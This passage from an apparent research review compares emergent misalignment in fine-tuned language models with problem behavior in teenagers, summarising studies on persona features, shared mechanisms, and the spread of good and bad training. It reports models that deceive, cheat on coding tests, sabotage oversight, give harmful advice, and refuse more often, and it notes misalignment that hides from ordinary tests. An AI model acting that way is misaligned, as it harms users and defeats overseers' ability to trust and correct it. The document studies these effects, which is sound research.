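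The strongest of the ten features, which they called "toxic persona", responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every misaligned model they examined. This is better evidence for a common cause than any factor analysis can provide, because changing a single feature would not have these effects if the misbehavior came from Thomson's overlapping influences.

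The toxic persona feature did not control every kind of misbehavior. Turning it up produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while turning up a feature for sarcasm did produce errors. Different training data also activated different features. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in features for sarcasm and gave more absurd answers, while models trained on subtly wrong advice had more activity in a feature for understatement. Models trained on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern, with more talk of control and privacy violations and less harmful advice. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only one model per dataset for this comparison, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

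One side experiment fits neither the view that all misbehavior has a single cause nor the view that each kind is entirely separate. A model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but it deceived more, made more things up and sabotaged oversight more often. The toxic persona feature was also more active in it, even though its misbehavior was not general.

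Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for a shared mechanism in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. They fine-tuned it separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how much each pushed the model toward misaligned answers.

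Three heads appeared in the top five of all three versions. Random rankings would have about .001 heads in common on average. Heads close to the layer where the effect was measured have an advantage, but even if only the 96 nearest heads could have made the lists, the expected number would be about .01.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9 to 22.9 percent for the medical version, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent for the financial one, and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent for the sports one. Replacing random heads had little effect. The three shared heads could also partly substitute for one another across versions. A shared mechanism therefore accounts for much of the misalignment in this model, although more than half of the medical version's misalignment remained.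 The rankings of all 368 heads correlated only .46 to .60 between versions, so other parts of the mechanism may be specific to one kind of training. All three versions started from the same network and learned from bad advice, and the final test used nine prompts.

Even a single named misbehavior may have several distinct forms inside a model. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy into three hypothesized modes and examined 948 situations in which a user puts social pressure on a model. A classifier that saw only the text of the answers could tell the modes apart 57.8 percent of the time, but the model's internal activity separated them perfectly from layer 14 onward. Perfect separation is weaker evidence than it sounds unless the researchers check it on new cases, because a network represents each case with so many numbers that a simple rule can often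 divide a few hundred cases in any way. The modes also depended on different attention components, which is better evidence that they are distinct. However, three situations that produce different internal activity could still contribute to one tendency to give in.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more skeptical about the whole phenomenon. Its experiments reproduced emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning, but the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first a few good examples appeared to erase the misalignment almost at once, but most of that came from a difference in response length. With lengths equalized, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned. Response length might also be worth checking in Wang and colleagues' finding that 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove misalignment from GPT-4o. The experiments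 in *An Emergent Mirage* also produced only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment.

### Similarity to the training data instead of a persona

In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues at the University of Chicago argued in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the persona is unnecessary. They propose that fine-tuning on bad examples changes a model's response to a new prompt to the extent that the prompt resembles those examples in the model's representations from before fine-tuning. On this account, misbehavior looks broad only because many ordinary questions resemble the training data.

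The researchers averaged the internal activity that the training examples produce in the original model, and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −.07 in the original models. The researchers could therefore predict which prompts would make a model misbehave before they fine-tuned it, which nobody had done with a persona.

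The correlation overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them in bins of up to 20, and correlated the bin averages, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the best layer for each model, though many other layers gave similar results. In three of their four datasets, the prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended. A request for life advice leaves far more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence, so opportunity may explain part of the effect. In the fourth dataset, insecure code, distance had no strong link to open-endedness.

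They next rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent. A malicious character would seem to have little reason to care about the format. Similarity to the test questions explains the drop directly for the medical data, because the questions are mostly ordinary conversation and the rewriting made the data less like them. It explains the drop less well for the insecure code, which should have become more like the questions when it was rewritten as advice.

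Li and colleagues also tested a claim by Anna Soligo and colleagues that models fine-tuned on different bad data develop nearly the same internal direction of misalignment. The claim held for datasets in the form of advice or chat, with similarities of about .8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −.04. Removing a model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model instead raised the rate to 15.3 percent. The two kinds of bad training thus produced unrelated directions in the same original model, which is among the clearest evidence reported against a single internal dimension.

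Finally, they compared fine-tuned models with models they had instructed to be evil. Harmfulness fell with distance from the training data in the fine-tuned models but not, on average, in the instructed ones (−.08), and they concluded that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. However, the four instructed models ranged from −.66 to +.69, so one of them did show the same pattern as the fine-tuned models.

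Defenders of the persona account can reasonably reply that a persona need not be equally strong everywhere. Wang and colleagues measured features whose activity varies by degree, and a malicious character that comes out more strongly in familiar settings would produce the same gradient. Li and colleagues' results rule out a uniform change of character, but not one that depends on the situation. However, a persona that can appear anywhere to any degree is hard to refute, as is Jessor's broad notion of unconventionality.

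The similarity account also has an unsolved problem. Adding a random word fragment to the end of a question barely changes its meaning, yet it moved the harmfulness of the answers by 50 to 75 points on a 100-point scale. Distance from the training data did not predict these swings. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the harmfulness scores did better, with correlations of .53 to .75, but because it was fitted to predict harm on other prompts, it describes the pattern more than it explains it. Much of this research depends on the rate of bad answers to eight fixed questions, and swings this large mean that the rate can vary a great deal with the questions' exact wording.

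The two accounts make the same prediction for Haseeb and Tahir's experiment. The medical, financial and sports datasets in that experiment all consist of advice, and Li and colleagues found that they lie close together in the model's representation, so one would expect shared heads with or without a persona. If a version fine-tuned on insecure code also depended on those three heads, the similarity account could not easily explain it.

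## What each view would imply for language models

If one of the three views also holds for language models, it should determine how training one behavior affects others. Under the one-factor view, training a model to stop deceiving people should also make it flatter them less and give less help with weapons, because one variable underlies all of these behaviors. If each behavior depends partly on a general tendency and partly on causes of its own, some of the improvement should carry over to other behaviors and some should be limited to deception. If there are several separate kinds of problem behavior, the improvement should carry over to other forms of dishonesty but not to help with weapons.

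| Question | One common factor | General tendency plus specific parts | Several separate kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does training one good behavior improve the rest? | Yes, in proportion to their loadings | Partly, and the trained behavior gains extra | Mainly others of the same kind |
| Does one bad behavior spread? | Yes, in the same proportions | Yes, but some bad training has only local effects | Mainly within its kind |
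| Can a few tests stand in for many? | Yes | For the general level only | Only with tests of every kind |

These predictions assume that training acts on whatever produces the correlations. It may not, and the correlations can't show whether it does.

### Why a correlation does not predict transfer

Suppose that deception loads .8 on a general factor, sycophancy loads .5, and nothing else connects them. Their correlation across many models is then .8 × .5 = .40. A developer now trains one model, and its deception falls by .4 standard deviations.

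If the training worked by lowering the general factor, the factor must have fallen by .4 / .8 = .5, and sycophancy falls by .5 × .5 = .25. If the training only taught the model something specific to deception, such as not inventing sources, sycophancy does not change. The correlation of .40 is compatible with both outcomes. Multiplying the fall in deception by the correlation gives .16, which is wrong in either case. It estimates how much less sycophantic a model is likely to be if one picks it because it already deceives less by the same amount.

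Under the one-factor view, the side effects can also be larger than the intended effect. If the developer had lowered sycophancy by .4 through the general factor, the factor would have fallen by .8 and deception by .64. Whichever behavior the developer trains, deception should change by .8 for every .5 change in sycophancy. Training that works on specific parts would change that ratio.

Low correlations don't rule out transfer either. OpenAI's alignment tests correlated only .107 on average across its models, yet training on health conversations improved scores on most of the other tests. If a single factor produced that correlation, the tests would have loadings of about .33, and training that shifted the factor by two standard deviations would move each test score by about .65 standard deviations. Comparing similar models therefore tells us little about what would happen if their general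 tendency changed.

### Training a model on one dark trait

No published study appears to apply problem behavior theory to language models, so the comparison with Jessor's teenagers is an inference. In the closest research, *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied a different cluster of human misconduct, the personality traits narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for gain), which tend to occur together. They first gave questionnaires and behavioral tasks to 318 adults, among whom Machiavellianism and psychopathy were more closely related to each other than to narcissism.

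They then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on items from standard personality questionnaires, paired with the answers that someone with an extreme score on one trait would give. The Machiavellian set had only 36 items. Afterward, the models took a questionnaire that shared no items with the training data. The table gives the change in each score, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged over the seven models and calculated from the published averages.

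| Trained on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +.95 | +1.70 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +.79 | +1.42 |

Training on any one trait raised all three, and training on the opposite answers lowered all three, but the proportions are more informative. Every change in the Machiavellianism row is about 1.2 times the corresponding change in the psychopathy row, as expected if a single factor drives both. Judging by its effect on these two traits, narcissism training moved the general factor about .86 times as far as psychopathy training did, which would raise narcissism by .68. Narcissism rose by 1.04, so about a third of the increase was specific to it. Osgood and colleagues found this kind of structure in young adults, and narcissism was also the trait least closely related to the others in people.

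The evidence is weaker than the neat proportions suggest, because the scores varied a great deal, with standard deviations often near 1, and a model that had learned to give unflattering answers to any personality question would produce much of the table. Lulla and colleagues also tested behavior, though only through written choices. Machiavellian models endorsed clearly unjustified harm in 54 percent of dilemmas, narcissistic models in 40 percent, and untrained models in 22 percent. The narcissistic models told slightly more lies for gain than the Machiavellian ones, an average of 1.62 against 1.43 in three trials, while the untrained models told 1.03. This reversal would count against a single dimension, but the difference in lying is small enough to be due to chance.

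Zvi Mowshowitz's less formal comparison in *On Emergent Misalignment* is closer to Jessor's view. He described the misaligned models as "antinormative", meaning that they do whatever seems superficially worst, and added that people really do this. Jessor's unconventionality also concerns a person's attitude toward norms, and it need not involve any wish to hurt people.

A dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, allows a rough check because it is unconventional but not harmful. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning on it causes emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues compared the internal directions of misalignment in models trained on these tastes with those in models trained on bad medical advice. The similarity was .80, as one would expect if a general unconventionality lay behind both. But when they rewrote the tastes as computer code, the similarity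 to the medical direction was −.12. A shared attitude to convention should not disappear when it is expressed in code, so much of the .80 probably comes from the conversational format of both datasets.

### Whether bad behavior has to spread

Under a strict one-factor view, a model could not learn one kind of misbehavior without the others. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that models could learn the narrow bad task alone, but that the general solution, in which the model misbehaves broadly, was more stable and more efficient.

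This partly supports both views. A model can learn one kind of misbehavior without the others, which a strict common factor would rule out. But ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce the general solution, in which they appear together, and the view that they are separate does not explain why. In the example of deception and sycophancy, the same model could learn one without the other or both together, depending on how the developer trains it. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict that narrow training would have such broad effects.

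The link between one bad act and other misconduct also seems to depend on whether the act breaks a norm. Betley and colleagues found no broad misbehavior in language models when the users in the training examples had asked for the insecure code. Osgood and colleagues proposed something similar for teenagers, that an act belongs to the general tendency only at ages when it is deviant.

### How good behavior generalizes

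Jagadeesh and colleagues have the broadest evidence that good behavior spreads too. Besides the model trained only on health conversations, they trained one on conversations from twelve domains that rewarded fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. It did better than a model with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests built by other researchers or teams, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

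Two control experiments make this more convincing. A model trained on conversations that excluded health and science still improved on health tests, so overlap in subject matter does not explain the gains. Another model was trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness instead of beneficial traits, and it did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests. The gains therefore depended on rewarding beneficial traits.

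A model can also score well on many alignment tests by refusing more often. The trained model refused 23.9 percent of the time on these tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues kept only the questions that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals explain part of the effect but not most of it.

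They also fine-tuned the trained model, and a version from before this training, on bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Earlier model | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | −.35 | −.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −.30 | −.21 |
| General misalignment | −.36 | −.08 |
| Alignment questions | −.46 | −.07 |
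| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | −.27 | −.16 |

On the main test, the bad advice damaged the trained model's medical answers nearly as much, but the damage spread much less. In terms of the worked example, the same lesson had acted mainly through the general factor in the earlier model and mainly on a specific part in the trained one. If so, a loading estimated in one model may not hold for another with a different training history. However, the earlier model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so a large amount of any such training might have had the same protective effect.

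Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, came closer to mirroring emergent misalignment by training only one kind of safe behavior at a time. They started with Mistral 7B, a small model that they had trained only to be helpful and that gave unsafe answers more than 90 percent of the time. They fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed requests that also involved other categories, such as weapons or misinformation, so that they could test the models on those categories.

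Every narrowly trained model became much safer, both in general and on the category left out. Even the least improved model's rate of harmful responses was about 56 percentage points lower than the original's. But the benchmark consists of harmful requests, so a model that refused anything that looked risky would do well in every category. The 500 helpful answers in the training data make blanket refusal less likely, but the benchmark can't detect it.

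Del Pinal and colleagues also tested whether the models had all become "good" in the same general way. They had written the safe answers under four sets of principles: consequentialism (judge acts by their results), deontology (follow moral rules), virtue ethics, and subordination to human authority. They then asked each model whether it agreed with 360 statements typical of these outlooks. Training on consequentialist answers made models agree more with utilitarian statements and less with rule-based ones, and deontological training had the opposite effect. The results were less clear for subordination, and the original model already leaned toward virtue ethics.

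A single dimension of goodness cannot explain why safety training pushed models in opposite directions on these statements. Training on any of the four sets of principles improved safety, but each set produced a different moral outlook. The opposite shifts may be superficial, though. If consequentialist training answers justify a refusal by its results, a model can learn to talk about results without weighing them any differently.

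Smaller experiments suggest the same conclusion. In *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a Llama model on well-behaved answers about biology policy raised its alignment score on environmental policy from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100. Its coherence score also rose, from 81.8 to 84.9, so part of the alignment gain may just be better writing.

Good behavior does not always spread as readily as bad behavior. In Domingues and colleagues' study, the models fine-tuned on good answers hardly changed, perhaps because they already gave good answers to ordinary questions. Del Pinal's model started out unsafe and had far more room to improve. The models that Vaugrante and colleagues misaligned and then retrained also had room to improve. The largest, GPT-4.1, went from .80 to .18 on harmful answers after it learned the correct answers to the same trivia questions. But the smallest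 version, trained on insecure code and then on secure code, did not improve (.21 before the secure code and .23 after).

### Whether a few tests can stand in for many

A company that wants to know how a new model will behave cannot test everything, so it matters how much a few tests reveal about the rest. If k tests each have a loading of λ on the general factor, the correlation between their total and the factor is

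r(total, G) = √( kλ² / (1 + (k − 1)λ²) )

The total of five tests that each load .7 on the general factor correlates .91 with that factor, so it locates a model on the factor quite precisely. But the total correlates only .7 × .91 = .64 with a sixth test that also loads .7, so it predicts 41 percent of the variation in that test. Adding more tests of other behaviors can never raise this above 49 percent (.7²).

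The views differ on what the remaining 51 percent is. On the strict one-factor view it is measurement error, so the five tests already capture most of what can be known about the sixth behavior. If it is instead specific to the sixth behavior, only testing that behavior can measure it. If the sixth test belongs to a separate kind of misbehavior whose factor correlates .5 with the factor behind the other five, those five predict only about 10 percent of the variation in the sixth.

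Measurements in language models favor testing more rather than less. Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. Jagadeesh and colleagues' test of beneficial traits correlated .25 on average with the other alignment tests. It correlated .84 with one test of deception and .85 with one of factual accuracy, but these are the highest of many correlations calculated on a small number of models, so they are probably too high.

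Tests can also miss misbehavior when they are run in the wrong setting. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, has tried several ways to repair misaligned models, including mixing in good data and further fine-tuning on good examples. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Evans, the repaired models looked aligned on ordinary tests, but misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the original training data. Similarly, a teenager may behave well at school and badly at an unchaperoned party, and checking more kinds of behavior at school would not reveal this. If settings matter this much, a model may need testing in many of them, whichever of the three views is right.

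### Where the comparison with teenagers breaks down

The adolescent evidence consists mostly of correlations between people, which do not show how one person changes. For example, faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slower ones, but a typist who speeds up makes more. Comparisons between finished models likewise do not show how one model changes during training.

Developers and safety researchers decide what counts as a failing in a model, much as adults decide what counts as problem behavior in teenagers. Petrova and Burden chose their 37 behaviors from reports of real incidents, testers' attempts to provoke bad behavior, theoretical work on AI safety, and developers' published safety priorities. A different list could yield a different structure. If a company began to count excessive refusal as a failing, a model that refuses often would go from good to bad on that measure without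 having changed. Similarly, drinking stops counting as a problem behavior once a teenager reaches the legal age, even if the teenager drinks no differently. But a teenager may drink partly because adults forbid it, whereas no one has shown that a model misbehaves because its developer objects.

The most important difference between language models and teenagers is that researchers can copy a model, which makes models easier to study. They can train one copy on good answers and the other on bad answers to the same questions, and attribute any difference in behavior to the answers because the copies started out the same. Researchers can also check inside the network whether the training changed the supposed common cause, which the reviews of prevention trials could not do for teenagers. Results from one model may not hold for another, so the experiment has to include models from several developers.

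### Whether human text passes on the human pattern

The resemblance between models and people may come from the human writing that models learn to predict. If characters in that writing who lie also tend to steal and hurt people, a model that predicts it well has to reflect that pattern, and the persona account would explain why a model that acquires one bad trait also acquires the others.

Some evidence supports this. In a talk titled *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans reported that the effect appears in models even before they are trained on human preferences. Later training therefore cannot be its only source, and learning from text is the obvious alternative. Narcissism also relates to the other two dark traits similarly in models and people, which is consistent with this explanation.

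Other evidence weakens or limits the idea. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained on text with different portrayals of AI, including one trained on more text about well-behaved AI. The text affected how misaligned the models were at first but not how readily bad behavior spread. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them gave similarly extreme answers. This doesn't refute the idea, because stories about human villains presumably remained in the text. The dependence on format that Li and colleagues found is harder to reconcile with the idea, since a villain who gives bad medical advice in conversation should also give it in code.

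Even if text does pass on a pattern, the pattern would come from what people write, not what they do. Fictional villains are usually bad in every way, while real teenagers who drink often don't steal. Problem behaviors should therefore cluster more tightly in a model that learned from stories than in the adolescent surveys, and the high correlations in Domingues and colleagues' study are consistent with that. Researchers could test this directly by training small models from scratch on text in which one kind of wrongdoing occurs independently of the others, then checking whether fine-tuning on that kind still leads to the others.

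### Findings that would favor each view

The most useful experiment would extend the table of dark traits to actual misbehavior. Researchers would take a dozen behaviors, train copies of a model on each in turn, in both good and bad directions, and measure all twelve every time. If a general factor carries the effects, the change in behavior j after training on a different behavior i should be

change(i → j) = g(i) × λ(j)

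where g(i) is how far training on i moved the general factor.

The one-factor view would gain the most support if this formula also held for the trained behavior, so that the behaviors changed in the same proportions whichever one the researchers trained. It would gain further support if the proportions stayed the same when the format of the training data changed, and if turning down one internal feature reversed all the changes.

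If problem behaviors share a general tendency but also have specific parts, training a model on one behavior should change the untrained behaviors in the same proportions, with an extra change in the trained one. The extra change should remain when researchers turn the general feature down. Training should also sometimes change one behavior and leave the other eleven alone, as Soligo and colleagues' narrow solution does.

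If there are several separate kinds of problem behavior, training a model on one behavior should cause large changes only in behaviors of the same kind. Training a model to deceive would increase its sycophancy and invented facts but not its willingness to help with weapons, however long the training went on, and the internal directions for the two kinds would be unrelated. Researchers would have to use the same format for all the training data, because otherwise the behaviors could fall into groups just because some of the data was advice and some was code.
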